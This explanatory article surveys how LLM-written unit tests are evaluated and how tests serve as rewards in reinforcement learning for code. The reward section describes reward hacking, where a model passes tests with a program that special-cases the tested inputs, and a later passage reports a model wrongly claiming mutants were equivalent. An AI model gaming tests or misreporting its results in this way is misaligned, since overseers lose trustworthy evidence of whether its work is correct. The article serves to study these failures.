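# Coverage of unit tests written by language models, and their use as rewards in training on code

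## How the strength of a test suite is measured

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and checks the result. Programmers have long written these tests by hand to find mistakes and to detect when a later change breaks something. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, a 2025 survey by Chu, Feng and colleagues, cites earlier surveys in which this work can take more than 15% of development time. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write many of these tests. The updated survey counts eight publications on the subject from 2023 and 75 from 2025.

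Tests are also used in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes attempts and receives a score for each. Developers need an automatic way to score the programs that a model writes, and they usually run tests. A weak test, which would let a bug through in a software project, gives a good score to a wrong program in training.

There are several ways to measure how good a set of tests is, and they can give conflicting results for the same tests. One small example can illustrate all of them.

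Suppose a shop charges 5 for delivery, and nothing on orders of at least 50. A programmer would write this rule as a function, a named piece of code that takes an input (the order total) and returns a result (the fee):

```
function delivery_fee(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The sign `>=` means "at least". A test case pairs an input with the result that the program should give. For example, an order of 60 should cost 0 to deliver, and an order of 20 should cost 5. These two test cases form a test suite, and the function passes both. In code, each test calls the function and then makes an assertion, a line that reports a failure unless a stated condition holds, such as "the fee equals 0".

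Testers call the source of the right answer the oracle. Here the oracle is the shop's rule, which gives 0 for an order of 60, and a person read the rule and wrote that number into an assertion. A second, trusted program could also serve as the oracle. Researchers who generate or judge tests usually pick one program, or one bug fix, and treat it as correct. Papers call this the reference solution, the "gold patch" or the "ground truth".

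### Coverage and mutants

The simplest measure is how much of the program the tests run. Line coverage is the share of lines they execute, and branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes they reach at the program's conditions, such as `if` statements. The test at 60 runs the `if` line and `return 0` but not `return 5`, so alone it covers two of the three lines inside the function and one of the condition's two outcomes. Adding the test at 20 brings both measures to 100%.

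The two kinds of coverage can differ. A programmer might instead set the fee to 5, change it to 0 if the total is at least 50, and then return it. An order of 60 then runs every line, so line coverage is 100%, but it tests only one of the decision's two outcomes.

Two tests, then, give full coverage, and neither of them looks at an order of exactly 50, which is where a programmer is most likely to slip. Mutation testing brings out this sort of gap. A tool makes copies of the program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the suite on every copy. The copies are mutants, and a test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. Here is what four mutants of the delivery function return:

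| Mutant | Order of 60 (should be 0) | Order of 20 (should be 5) | Order of 50 (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free only above 50 | 0 | 5 | 5: killed |
| Free from 51 | 0 | 5 | 5: killed |
| Returns 1 in place of 0 | 1: killed | 5 | 1: killed |
| Returns 6 in place of 5 | 0 | 6: killed | 0 |

The tests at 60 and 20 kill two of the four mutants. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the mutation score as the number of mutants killed divided by the number generated, so the score here is 50%. A third test at 50, expecting 0, kills the other two and raises the score to 100%. Coverage doesn't change because it was already full.

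Tests written by real models have the same weakness. Wang, Xu and colleagues describe a date-checking function that rejects any day in April below 1 or above 30. One mutant changes "below 1" to "1 or below", so it also rejects April 1. In their study, Llama-3.3 tended to test day 0 and days from 2 upward, where both versions give the same result, and often left out day 1, the only day where they differ. For one function in the study, model-written tests reached 100% line and branch coverage but had a mutation score of 4%. This is a single case, and judging how well coverage predicts bug detection in general requires larger experiments.

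The gap exists because coverage records only whether a test runs a line. To kill a mutant, a test must run the altered line with an input for which the alteration makes a difference, and that difference must reach something that an assertion checks. An order of 60 runs the altered line in "free only above 50", but the decision is the same as in the original code.

Without the assertions, the tests would still call the function with 60 and 20 but ignore the answers. Every line would still run, so coverage would stay at 100%. The suite would kill none of the mutants, because nothing in it compares 1 with 0 or 6 with 5, though it would still detect a mutant that crashed. Coverage can also be high when the assertions are present but wrong. Chu and colleagues mention an experiment by Koziolek et al. in which a model's tests ran every statement of a program called CRC_GEN without containing one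 correct assertion.

One problem with mutation scores is that some mutants cannot be killed by any test. If order totals are whole numbers, a mutant that changes "free from 50" to "free above 49" behaves the same on every input. Such a mutant is called equivalent, and it keeps the score below 100% however good the tests are. No tool can reliably remove equivalent mutants, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) avoids the problem by keeping a mutant only if a language model, shown both versions of the function, can write a test that distinguishes them. This filter presumably also removes some real faults that the model fails to expose.

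The score also depends on which mutants the tool makes. With whole-number totals, "free only above 50" and "free from 51" are the same program, so the table counts one mistake twice. Removing either one raises the first suite's score from 50% to 67%, with no change to the tests. Tests can also duplicate one another. A test at 70 expecting 0 kills only the mutant that the test at 60 already kills. Redundancy is the extent to which the tests in a suite catch the same wrong programs, and it is one reason a long suite can be weak.

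### When the code under test is wrong

The discussion so far assumed that the delivery function is correct. Suppose instead that the programmer typed `>` for `>=`, so that the shop wrongly charges 5 on an order of exactly 50. A language model asked to write tests for this code picks a good input, 50, works out what the code returns, and asserts that the fee is 5. The test passes until somebody repairs the function, then fails, which wrongly suggests that the repair introduced a bug.

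Charoosaei and colleagues call this a fault-enforcing test. They define it by two runs, one on the faulty code and one on the corrected code, which leave four possibilities:

| Test | On the buggy function | On the corrected function | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 should give 0 | fails | passes | fault-revealing |
| 50 should give 5 | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
| 60 should give 0 | passes | passes | weak |
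| 20 should give 6 | fails | fails | invalid |

EvoSuite and Randoop, two test generators older than those based on language models, also assert whatever the code currently does. This is defensible for regression tests, which are meant to flag changes from the current version. But if that version has a bug, the tests assert the buggy behavior.

Pipelines built on language models can produce the same result when they repair failed tests. If a program returns a different value from the one a test expects, MutGen, a system by Wang, Xu and colleagues, instructs the model to put the program's value into the test. On the buggy shop, this would change a test that correctly expects 0 at 50 into one that expects 5. Wang, Xu and colleagues state that they assume the original code is correct and that this can produce wrong oracles. Discarding failed tests would be no better, because the only test in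 the table that finds the bug fails on the current code.

Neither coverage nor mutation score reveals any of this. The tests at 60 and 20, plus the copied one at 50, cover the buggy function completely. If a mutation tool changes the buggy function's `>` to `>=`, the resulting mutant is the correct program. The copied test fails on it, which counts as killing the mutant and raises the mutation score. This is consistent with work by Zhao et al., summarized by Chu and colleagues, in which coverage and mutation scores were useful for regression-style comparisons but unreliable when a model had written the tests from buggy code.

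### Counting wrong verdicts

Another approach is to run the suite on many programs known to be correct or incorrect, and count how many correct ones it fails and how many incorrect ones it passes. This needs a reference solution, or at least trustworthy labels.

A test is valid, or "sound" in some papers, if the reference solution passes it. With the correct delivery function as the reference, "50 should give 5" is not valid. (Charoosaei and colleagues use "invalid" more narrowly, for tests that fail on both versions.) A valid test may still catch very little, as with "an order of 1,000 should give 0". Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, therefore also want tests to be discriminative, meaning that plausible wrong programs fail them.

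A whole suite is judged by which programs it accepts, meaning those that pass every test. A false positive is a wrong program that the suite accepts, and a false negative is a correct program that it rejects. Unlike in medical testing, "positive" here means that no problem was found. The table shows the results of running three suites on five programs. All three suites contain the tests at 60 and 20, and two also have a test at 50.

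| Program | Correct? | Tests at 60 and 20 only | Plus "50 gives 0" | Plus "50 gives 5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free from 50 | yes | accepts | accepts | rejects (false negative) |
| Charges 5 below 50, otherwise free | yes | accepts | accepts | rejects (false negative) |
| Free only above 50 | no | accepts (false positive) | rejects | accepts (false positive) |
| Always charges 5 | no | rejects | rejects | rejects |
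| Free below 50, charges 5 from 50 | no | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| True positive rate | | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| True negative rate | | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

In *CodeContests+*, a dataset of programming-contest problems with generated tests, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat each test suite as a yes-or-no classifier of programs and measure it by two rates. The true positive rate is the share of correct programs that the suite accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong programs that it rejects. They interpret a low true positive rate mainly as a sign of faulty tests, and a low true negative rate mainly as a sign of gaps in the suite.

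Neither rate means much alone, since a suite that rejects every program has a true negative rate of 100%. A program must pass every test, so adding a test can never lower the true negative rate, but one bad test can reduce the true positive rate to zero, as the last column shows.

These rates also depend on the programs in the sample. Wang, Liu and colleagues used submissions from real contestants, each labelled with its verdict. A mutation score is similar to the true negative rate, but it uses programs with deliberately inserted bugs instead of programs that people got wrong by mistake.

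### Three ways to obtain a test

How likely a test is to be valid depends a good deal on who or what supplies the expected result.

The most direct method is to have the model write both the input and the expected output, such as an input of 50 and an output of 0. Xu, Zhang and colleagues do this, then run the reference solution on the input to check the output. The output is the part most likely to be wrong, because the model has to predict what a correct program would return without running one. Chu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yuan et al. in which assertion errors accounted for 85.5% of the generated tests' failed runs. Where no separate reference solution exists, researchers may use the program being tested instead. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) counts a model's assertion as correct if it runs successfully on the program under test. This check works if the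 program is correct, but if the program has a bug, it accepts assertions that expect the buggy output.

The model can also write only the test input and use a trusted reference solution to produce the expected output. For example, someone runs the reference solution on an order of 50 and records its output, 0. Wang, Liu and colleagues build contest tests this way, but have the model write a small program that generates the inputs, because it could not write out a network with a million points directly. Since the expected outputs come from the reference solution, they include any mistakes it makes.

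Test inputs can still be invalid. The shop's rule doesn't cover negative orders, but if a test checks the fee on an order of minus 20, the reference solution will return 5, and a correct program that stops with an error message will fail. Problems with several right answers cause similar trouble because a recorded output is only one of those answers. These problems need a checking program as the oracle instead of a fixed answer.

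The remaining option is to show the model only the specification and no code. A model that reads only "free delivery on orders of at least 50" has no buggy behavior to copy, so its test for an order of 50 will expect a delivery charge of 0, whatever the shop's software does. AugmenTest, a system in the survey by Chu and colleagues, derives assertions this way from documentation and developers' comments.

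There is some evidence that models can follow a stated requirement over faulty code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) had five models produce oracles for ten real bugs from a Java library, with the intended behavior written as a business requirement. The oracles agreed more closely with the requirement than with the running system. Ten bugs is a small sample, and the researchers wrote each requirement by looking at the bug's fix, so the requirements were probably clearer on the crucial point than most real documents are. A requirement can also be wrong. If a shop meant to offer free delivery on orders of 50 or more but its notice said "free delivery over 50", a careful reader would write a test that expects a delivery charge on an order of exactly 50, and the error would come from the specification.

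### From verdict to reward

In training, the standard rule for turning test results into a reward, as Xu and colleagues write it, gives a program 1 if its output equals the expected output on every test, and 0 otherwise. They state that their formula assumes an ideal test suite. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implements a minimal version in about 20 lines of code. The code puts the program and its tests in a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 1.0 if the run succeeds or 0.0 if it fails or takes longer than three seconds. Some teams use other numbers for the same rule, such as Wang, Liu and colleagues, who give +1 and −1.

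All-or-nothing scoring gives the model nothing to learn from when every attempt at a hard problem fails at least one test, because all the attempts score 0. The common alternative is to score each program by the share of tests it passes, but this can give a near miss the same score as a program that is hardly an attempt at the task. With the three correct tests at 60, 20 and 50, the program that is free only above 50 would score 2/3, which seems fair, but so would a program that returns 0 when the order is exactly 60 and 5 for everything else.

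Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models both with and without partial credit for programs that pass only some of the tests, and found that partial credit did not reliably improve the final results. In their main setup, the share of problems solved on the first try was 40.9% with partial credit and 40.6% without. The share solved within 16 tries was 55.6% with partial credit and 57.6% without. They argue that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct.

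Either way, the reward measures only how a program does on the tests. If the suite has no assertions, every program that runs without crashing earns a 1. Even the best suite in this example can reward a wrong program. The tests at 60, 20 and 50 have full coverage and a mutation score of 100%, and they give the right result for all five programs in the table. But a program that returns 0 for orders of exactly 50 or 60, and 5 for all others, passes all three tests and earns the full reward, even though it would wrongly charge 5 on an order of 80. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward without doing the intended task, here by writing a program that handles only the tested inputs.

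## Tests for single functions

The smallest testing task is to write tests for one function, with no wider project to understand. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave this task to four language models and used their method, BlindSpotEval, to look for the kinds of input and behavior that the tests missed.

Shi and colleagues took 895 Java functions from the top 5% by complexity in a large collection of public source code. A typical one has about 35 lines. GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.6-flash, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-Coder-30B each wrote tests for every function under four prompting strategies, producing 14,320 results. Shi and colleagues call each result a test, but it is a whole file that can hold several test cases.

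In the zero-shot strategy, the model receives the code and writes the tests directly. In intention-planning, it first writes a plan of the inputs, branches and errors to test. Mutation feedback adds one round in which the model receives a summary of the mutants its tests failed to kill. The last strategy uses Panta, a separate tool that looks for untested paths through the code, prompts the model to write tests for them, and tries to repair tests that fail.

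### What BlindSpotEval measures

BlindSpotEval has one measure for each step of a test: choosing the inputs, running the function and checking the result.

Boundary-value adequacy is how well the tests cover the input values worth trying. A program reads the test file, notes which values the tests pass to each of the function's parameters, and compares them with a list derived from the parameter's type and from comparisons in the code. The tests should pass zero and a negative number to a numeric parameter, an empty value to a text or list parameter, and both values to a true-or-false parameter. Any parameter that can be null, Java's marker for a missing value, should be null at least once. If the code compares a number with a constant, the tests should try values below, at and above the constant.

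For the delivery function, the list has five entries: zero, a negative number, and totals below, at and above 50. Tests at 60 and 20 cover two of the five, so they score 40%, and adding a test at 50 raises this to 60%. If a function has several parameters, the score is the average over them. The list does not reflect what the function is for. The shop's rule does not cover negative orders, but a suite without one still loses 20 percentage points. A low score therefore means that some kind of input is missing, which is not always a fault in the tests.

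Control-flow adequacy uses mutants, each aimed at one decision or one block of code. An `if` condition has two mutants, one that makes it always true and one that makes it always false, and killing each earns half a point. In the delivery function, the always-true mutant never charges for delivery, so the test with an order of 20 kills it. The always-false mutant always charges 5, so the test with an order of 60 kills it. The two tests get full marks on this measure, although neither tries an order of 50.

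For other constructs, the mutant removes some code, and the tests earn a point if they kill the mutant. These constructs include `throw` statements, which report an error; catch blocks, which run after an error; and `default` groups, which run when a value matches none of the listed cases. Any construct that the tests never reach scores zero.

Oracle strength measures how well the assertions detect wrong results. The tool changes the type of error a function throws or the value it returns, for instance by turning true into false or adding 1 to a number. Two of the mutants in the earlier table, "returns 1 in place of 0" and "returns 6 in place of 5", are of this kind. The tests get credit only if their assertions detect the change, not if it just makes them crash. This measure leaves out results that the tests never reach, so a suite can skip the difficult parts of a function and still score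 well.

### What the tests leave out

Shi and colleagues first ran every test file on the original function, which they took as correct. Of the 14,320 files, 10.0% did not compile and 9.7% compiled but failed when run, 19.7% in total. An assertion with the wrong expected result caused 623 of these failures, about 4% of all files. Another 7.5% were placeholders containing only an assertion that true is true, which Panta produces when it has no real test. Excluding the failures, the placeholders and a few unclassified cases left 72.1% of the files for scoring.

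Most of the excluded files came from Qwen3-Coder-30B. Shi and colleagues had to exclude 65.3% of its files, compared with 13.4% for GPT-5.4, 15.3% for Gemini-3.6-flash and 17.5% for Gemma-4-31B. Without Qwen, the overall share would be about 15% instead of 28%. By strategy, the share excluded was 21.5% for intention-planning, 26.6% for mutation feedback, 30.7% for Panta and 32.7% for zero-shot. Older models did worse on the harder task of writing tests for whole classes. In *Prompt engineering in LLMs for automated unit test generation*, Ouédraogo, Kaboré and colleagues (2026) report that up to 86% of the tests from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Mistral models did not compile.

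The files that ran often left out boundary values. They supplied null in 34.8% of the cases where it applied, a negative number in 23.8% and an empty value in 38.8%. These three categories make up about three quarters of all the boundary values on the lists. For true and false, the average was above 93%. Shi and colleagues suggest that models do well when the type or the code spells out the alternatives, but badly when they have to think of an unusual input themselves.

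The prompt made a large difference, however. This is how often the tests supplied null for the three models whose files mostly ran:

| Model | Zero-shot | Intention-planning | Mutation feedback | Panta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 66% | 69% | 26% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 31% | 62% | 66% | 32% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22% | 33% | 34% | 36% |

Asking for a plan doubled the share of cases in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini supplied null, so these models can supply it when prompted to list inputs. But GPT-5.4 supplied empty values less often with a plan (40% of cases) than without one (49%).

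The true shares may be somewhat higher than all these figures, because the program that analyzes the tests could not determine the value of 29.3% of the arguments and does not count a null it cannot trace. Two of the researchers checked 780 cases where the program did produce a result, and they almost always agreed with it.

Control-flow scores were lowest for catch blocks, which handle errors (0.100 out of 1), and `default` groups, which handle cases not matched elsewhere (0.312). Ordinary `if` conditions scored 0.448. To test a catch block, a test usually has to trigger an error, and no combination of model and strategy did this well. GPT-5.4 scored 0.11 with planning and 0.18 with Panta, and Gemma scored 0.01 in the zero-shot setting. The measure may be partly responsible, because some catch blocks only log a message. Few unit tests would check for that message, so even a careful suite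 would miss its removal.

The rule for awarding credit also has a large effect on the score. When Shi and colleagues counted an `if` condition as checked if the tests killed any one of its mutants, PIT, a widely used mutation tool for Java, gave a score of 0.927. Their own rule, which requires the tests to kill both the true and the false version of the condition, gave less than half that.

Assertions were the strongest part of the tests. When a test reached a return value, it detected a change to that value 84.2% of the time. For errors, the rate was 62.5%. The assertions were weak at checking the values inside objects. In one group of mutants, the function returned an object of the right type but with default values inside, and the tests detected only 53 of 163. An assertion that the result is not null would pass on such an object.

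Complexity does not explain all of this. Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 and Gemma write tests for 700 simple functions, typically three lines long. Negative and empty inputs were again among the least covered, while the tests nearly always covered both true and false. Coverage of null was better, but only 74 parameters in the simple set could be null. The set had no catch blocks that the method could score, so the results don't show whether models also neglect error handling in simple code.

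Citing earlier research, Shi and colleagues say that the models share the "happy-path bias" of human-written suites, a preference for ordinary inputs and expected outcomes. This suggests that the gaps are not peculiar to language models. But Shi and colleagues did not score human-written tests on the same functions, so their results cannot show whether models are better or worse than programmers. The gaps also matter even if programmers share them, because a project whose programmers rarely test null gains little from generated tests that rarely test it either.

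### Returning surviving mutants to the model

One remedy is to show the model which faults its tests would miss. MutGen, the system by Wang, Xu and colleagues, does this in a loop:

1. The model, Llama-3.3 70B, summarizes the function in one to three sentences. The summary replaces the programmer's comments, which sometimes misled the model.
2. PIT creates the mutants and marks each one as killed, surviving, or on a line that no test runs.
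3. The model receives the code, the summary and this report, and writes new tests aimed at the mutants that remain.
4. MutGen runs the tests. Any that fail go back to the model with the error message, and MutGen drops those that the model cannot repair.
5. PIT runs the mutants again on the enlarged suite, and the process returns to step 3 until the score stops rising.

On the date-checking function, a plain request for tests gave a mutation score of 53%, and the score did not improve over four rounds. MutGen reached 70% after one round and 100% after two.

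Wang, Xu and colleagues compared the methods on 104 short programming exercises (HumanEval-Java) and 100 harder algorithm problems (LeetCode-Java). The scores for MutGen are from a single pass:

| Functions | Method | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Java | EvoSuite | 95.6% | 93.4% | 69.5% |
| | Model without feedback | 96.2% | 92.8% | 77.9% |
| | MutGen | 98.3% | 95.8% | 89.5% |
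| LeetCode-Java | EvoSuite | 99.0% | 98.9% | 58.9% |
| | Model without feedback | 96.3% | 92.7% | 69.9% |
| | MutGen | 98.4% | 94.8% | 89.1% |

The methods have similar coverage but different mutation scores. On the LeetCode problems, EvoSuite has the best coverage and the worst mutation score. After four rounds, MutGen killed 93.3% of the mutants in the first set and 94.7% in the second. Some of the surviving mutants were in code that can never run. Others changed values that had little effect on the result, and the model did not find a way to expose them.

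These gains were measured on the same mutants that MutGen received feedback on, because one tool produces both the feedback and the final score. Feedback may also matter less than the code summary, since removing the summary hurt performance most when Wang, Xu and colleagues removed one component at a time. The study also includes no real bugs.

Shi and colleagues' results offer a partial check, because boundary-value adequacy does not depend on mutants. Compared with planning alone, one round of mutation feedback raised the share of cases in which Gemma tested a value exactly at a boundary from 56% to 88%, and the share in which GPT-5.4 tested negative numbers from 43% to 62%. The feedback thus improved the test inputs by a separate standard, though it did little for catch blocks.

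Letting a model retry seems to help more than giving it elaborate instructions. *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini on one mutant at a time from ten Python projects. Letting the model revise a failed test up to ten times worked better than asking once. Making it state a hypothesis and run an experiment before each test cost more and succeeded about as often. With those instructions, the model also tended to claim that mutants it could not kill were equivalent, usually wrongly.

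A fixed tool such as PIT makes the same few kinds of change to any code. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes AdverTest, a system in which a language model writes the mutants instead. One copy of the model writes tests and another writes mutants. They take turns, and the test writer always goes last. The test writer receives the surviving mutants and adds tests to kill them. The mutant writer then adds faults on lines that no test runs, and new variations on lines where earlier mutants survived.

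Chang and colleagues evaluated AdverTest on 200 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects, with the buggy and repaired versions of each program. One bug, in a charting library's code for placing blocks inside a container, crashed the program if the left block was wider than the container. AdverTest's first tests missed it, as did the tests from four other tools. But the mutant writer produced 70 mutants, and two of those that survived the tests resembled the bug. For instance, one replaced a maximum with a minimum. In response, the test writer wrote a test with a container narrower than the left block, which exposed the bug.

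The comparison used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the model. HITS, the strongest earlier system in the comparison, has a model write tests for one slice of a function at a time.

| Tool | Line coverage | Real bugs detected |
|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 69.5% | 44.4% |
| HITS | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| AdverTest | 62.3% | 66.6% |

AdverTest's lead over HITS is modest here but was much larger with a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B (57.1% against 33.9%). On a second set of 47 bugs, the difference was two bugs.

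A smaller experiment, on 50 of the bugs with GPT-OSS-120B, suggests where the improvement comes from. The full system detected 54% of these bugs, compared with 26% without the back-and-forth. It detected 34% when the test writer received a list of unexecuted lines instead of the surviving mutants, and 46% when a conventional tool wrote the mutants. The difference between 46% and 54% is only four bugs.

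All the tools in this comparison wrote their tests from the repaired program, and Chang and colleagues then ran the tests on the buggy one. The percentages therefore measure how well the tests would catch a bug that someone introduces later, not how many bugs the tools would find in code that is already wrong.

### Mutants at Meta

Companies can design mutants to resemble the faults that worry them most. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACH, which Meta used on code from Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and other products. An engineer describes a concern, in this case past privacy bugs. A language model adds a similar bug to the code and writes a test that passes on the original and fails on the altered version. ACH keeps a test only if it catches a fault that no existing test catches.

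This arrangement makes equivalent mutants much less of a problem, because they only waste computing time and never lead to a test that an engineer has to review.

ACH produced 571 tests from 10,795 classes (units of code that group related functions). A tool that kept only tests with new line coverage would have discarded 277 of them, almost half. Engineers reviewed 191 tests and accepted 73%, although they judged only 36% to be relevant to privacy. The Messenger team accepted 90% and the WhatsApp team 56%, a difference that Foster and colleagues suggest team culture may explain. The acceptance rates don't measure whether the tests ever caught a bug.

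*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later project that looked for bugs directly, by generating tests for code changes that engineers had just proposed. In the more successful of its two main methods, a model infers the likely purpose of a change and how it might go wrong. It adds those mistakes to the old code to create mutants, and writes tests to detect them. The system then runs the tests on the new code. If a test passes on the old code but fails on the new code, the change may contain a bug, or the engineer may have intended the difference in behavior.

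This method produced at least one such failure for 7.9% of changes, against 1.6% for ACH-style tests written without knowledge of the change. Telling bugs from intended changes was harder. The study covered 22,126 generated tests, and the team took 41 suspicious failures to engineers. Only eight were real bugs, but they arose in live development and had not been planted. Four of them would have caused serious failures.

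### Whether the scores predict real bugs

Most of these results rely on coverage or mutation scores because real bugs are scarce. Doubts about coverage go back to *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014), which drew test suites of different sizes from the existing tests of large Java programs and compared their coverage with their ability to kill mutants. Suites with higher coverage killed more mutants, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was low to moderate.

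The study used mutants in place of real faults, so it tested whether one indirect measure predicts another. Evidence is mixed on whether mutants are a good substitute. Shi and colleagues cite *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) as evidence that test suites that kill more mutants also detect more real faults. A later study by Papadakis et al. found that this relationship also largely disappears among suites of equal size.

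*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated both lines of work with model-written tests. Eleven models wrote tests for 318 Java functions with real bugs from Defects4J. Some models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, so there were 13 configurations, which produced 101,123 test cases in total. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the repaired function and failed on the buggy one.

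The table gives their correlations with the share of real bugs detected. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Zhao and colleagues call anything below 0.4 weak.

| Comparison | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Between models, tests written from correct code | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Within one model, tests written from correct code | usually below 0.2 | weak |
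| Between models, tests written from buggy code | weak | not applicable |

If one model's tests have higher branch coverage than another's, they probably also detect more bugs, provided that both models saw correct code. Suite size does not explain this, because the correlations were still 0.86 for coverage and 0.83 for mutation score when Zhao and colleagues cut every suite to ten tests. They suggest that size matters less here than in earlier studies because a model writes as many tests as a function seems to need, whereas the earlier researchers set the sizes themselves. However, the comparison between models uses only 13 data points, and other kinds of coverage gave weaker correlations, around 0.6.

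The weak correlations within a model are harder to interpret because each configuration wrote only one suite per version of a function, so the analysis compares suites for different functions. A model was not much more likely to catch bugs in the functions it covered well, but this comparison cannot show whether coverage would help someone choose between two suites for the same function.

The strong result also comes from a narrow range of tools, because all the models received the same kind of prompt. EvoSuite, which works on different principles, had the highest coverage in Chang and colleagues' comparison but detected far fewer bugs than HITS or AdverTest.

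When the models wrote tests from buggy code, coverage was no longer a useful predictor, even for comparisons between models, because some tests ran the faulty line and then asserted the faulty result. Mutation testing does not apply here because it starts from tests that pass on the current code.

Nobody has yet checked BlindSpotEval's measures in a comparable way. Shi and colleagues show which inputs and error paths the tests leave out, but their study includes no real bugs. It is therefore unknown how many bugs models would find if they tested null and negative inputs more often.

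## Test suites written from a specification: TestSuiteBench

In the experiments on single functions, the model could usually read the code it was testing. A team building new software starts with only a description of what the program should do. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured how well coding agents write tests from such a description. These agents are language models that can run commands and edit files over many steps. Each agent received a specification for a whole program and had to write a complete test suite without access to the program or its code.

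TestSuiteBench came out in October 2026 and covers 165 open-source command-line programs, from cmatrix, which fills the screen with falling characters, to the database SQLite. The tests are larger than unit tests because each one runs the whole program and checks results such as the text it prints or the files it creates.

### The reference tests

To judge the agents' tests, Egashira and colleagues used trusted tests for the same programs from an earlier benchmark, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026). In that benchmark, agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that they can run but not read. Its tests had to work on a rebuilt program in any programming language. Few projects had such tests, so an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them for 200 programs.

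This agent could read the source code, the documentation and any existing tests. It ran the program on many inputs and turned the results into assertions. It kept measuring line coverage and wrote more tests for lines that no test had run. This loop produced a median of 750 tests per program, about a fifth of them adapted from the projects' own suites. A single request for a thorough suite produced an average of 28 tests per program, and six requests on separate topics produced 52.

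Yang and colleagues also tried to remove weak assertions. An automatic checker flagged tests that, for example, looked only at whether the program exited normally or searched the output for a very short piece of text, and the agent rewrote them. These checks reduced the share of tests that a trivially wrong dummy program passed from 18.5% to 3.7% on average. Yang and colleagues then deleted the tests it still passed.

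On a sample of 100 programs, the generated suites ran 79.7% of the lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. Many of those projects mainly test individual functions. On 12 projects with suites that test the whole program, the agent's suites averaged 62.2% and the developers' suites 66.1%. An agent that can see the code and measure its progress can therefore write tests that run about as much of a program as developers' tests do. Yang and colleagues did not compare how many faults the two kinds of suite catch.

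### Specifications and mutants

Egashira and colleagues removed tests that needed the internet, used too much computing power or gave inconsistent results. They kept 165 of the 200 programs, with a median of 679 reference tests per program. The developers' documentation left out too much to support good tests, so GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a new specification for each program, describing every behavior that the reference tests check.

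To find gaps in a draft specification, Egashira and colleagues had agents write a program and a test suite from it. A model judged whether each failure came from the agent's work or from the specification, and an agent corrected the specification where necessary. They repeated this until the specification caused fewer than 5% of the failures among the generated tests. The finished specifications have a median of about 5,600 words in 23 sections.

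The mutants come from the same material:

1. For each section of the specification, a program selects up to six reference tests that check something in it.
2. For each of these tests, an agent changes the original source code to break the behavior that the test checks, ideally without making any other test fail.
3. Egashira and colleagues run all the reference tests on the mutants and keep the three best for each section, favoring those that fail the fewest other tests.
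4. An agent revises any mutant that still breaks unrelated behavior.
5. Egashira and colleagues drop a mutant if its intended test does not kill it, or if more than 20% of the other tests do.

This left an average of 74 mutants per program. Exactly one reference test fails for 73% of them, up from 32% before the revisions. Because the reference tests kill every mutant, none is equivalent to the original program, and a score of 100% is possible.

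A mutant can be too narrow to be useful. One reference test for hostctl, a tool that manages a computer's list of domain names, adds three domains at once. When Egashira and colleagues gave the agent no special instructions, its mutant failed only if the domains were site1.test, site2.test and site3.test, so a good test with other names would miss it. They then told the agent to change the underlying logic, and the new mutant drops all but the first of three domains, whatever their names. They also checked the mutants for fixed values of this kind and removed the ones they found.

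### Results for six agents

Egashira and colleagues told the agents in the prompt that their score would depend on mutants, and asked for at least one meaningful test of each documented behavior. They ran every generated test three times on the original program and counted only the valid, consistent ones toward the mutation score. In a separate task, they had the same agents write a program from each specification and graded the programs with the reference tests.

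| Agent | Mutation score | Valid tests | Reference tests that its own program passed | Cost per test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

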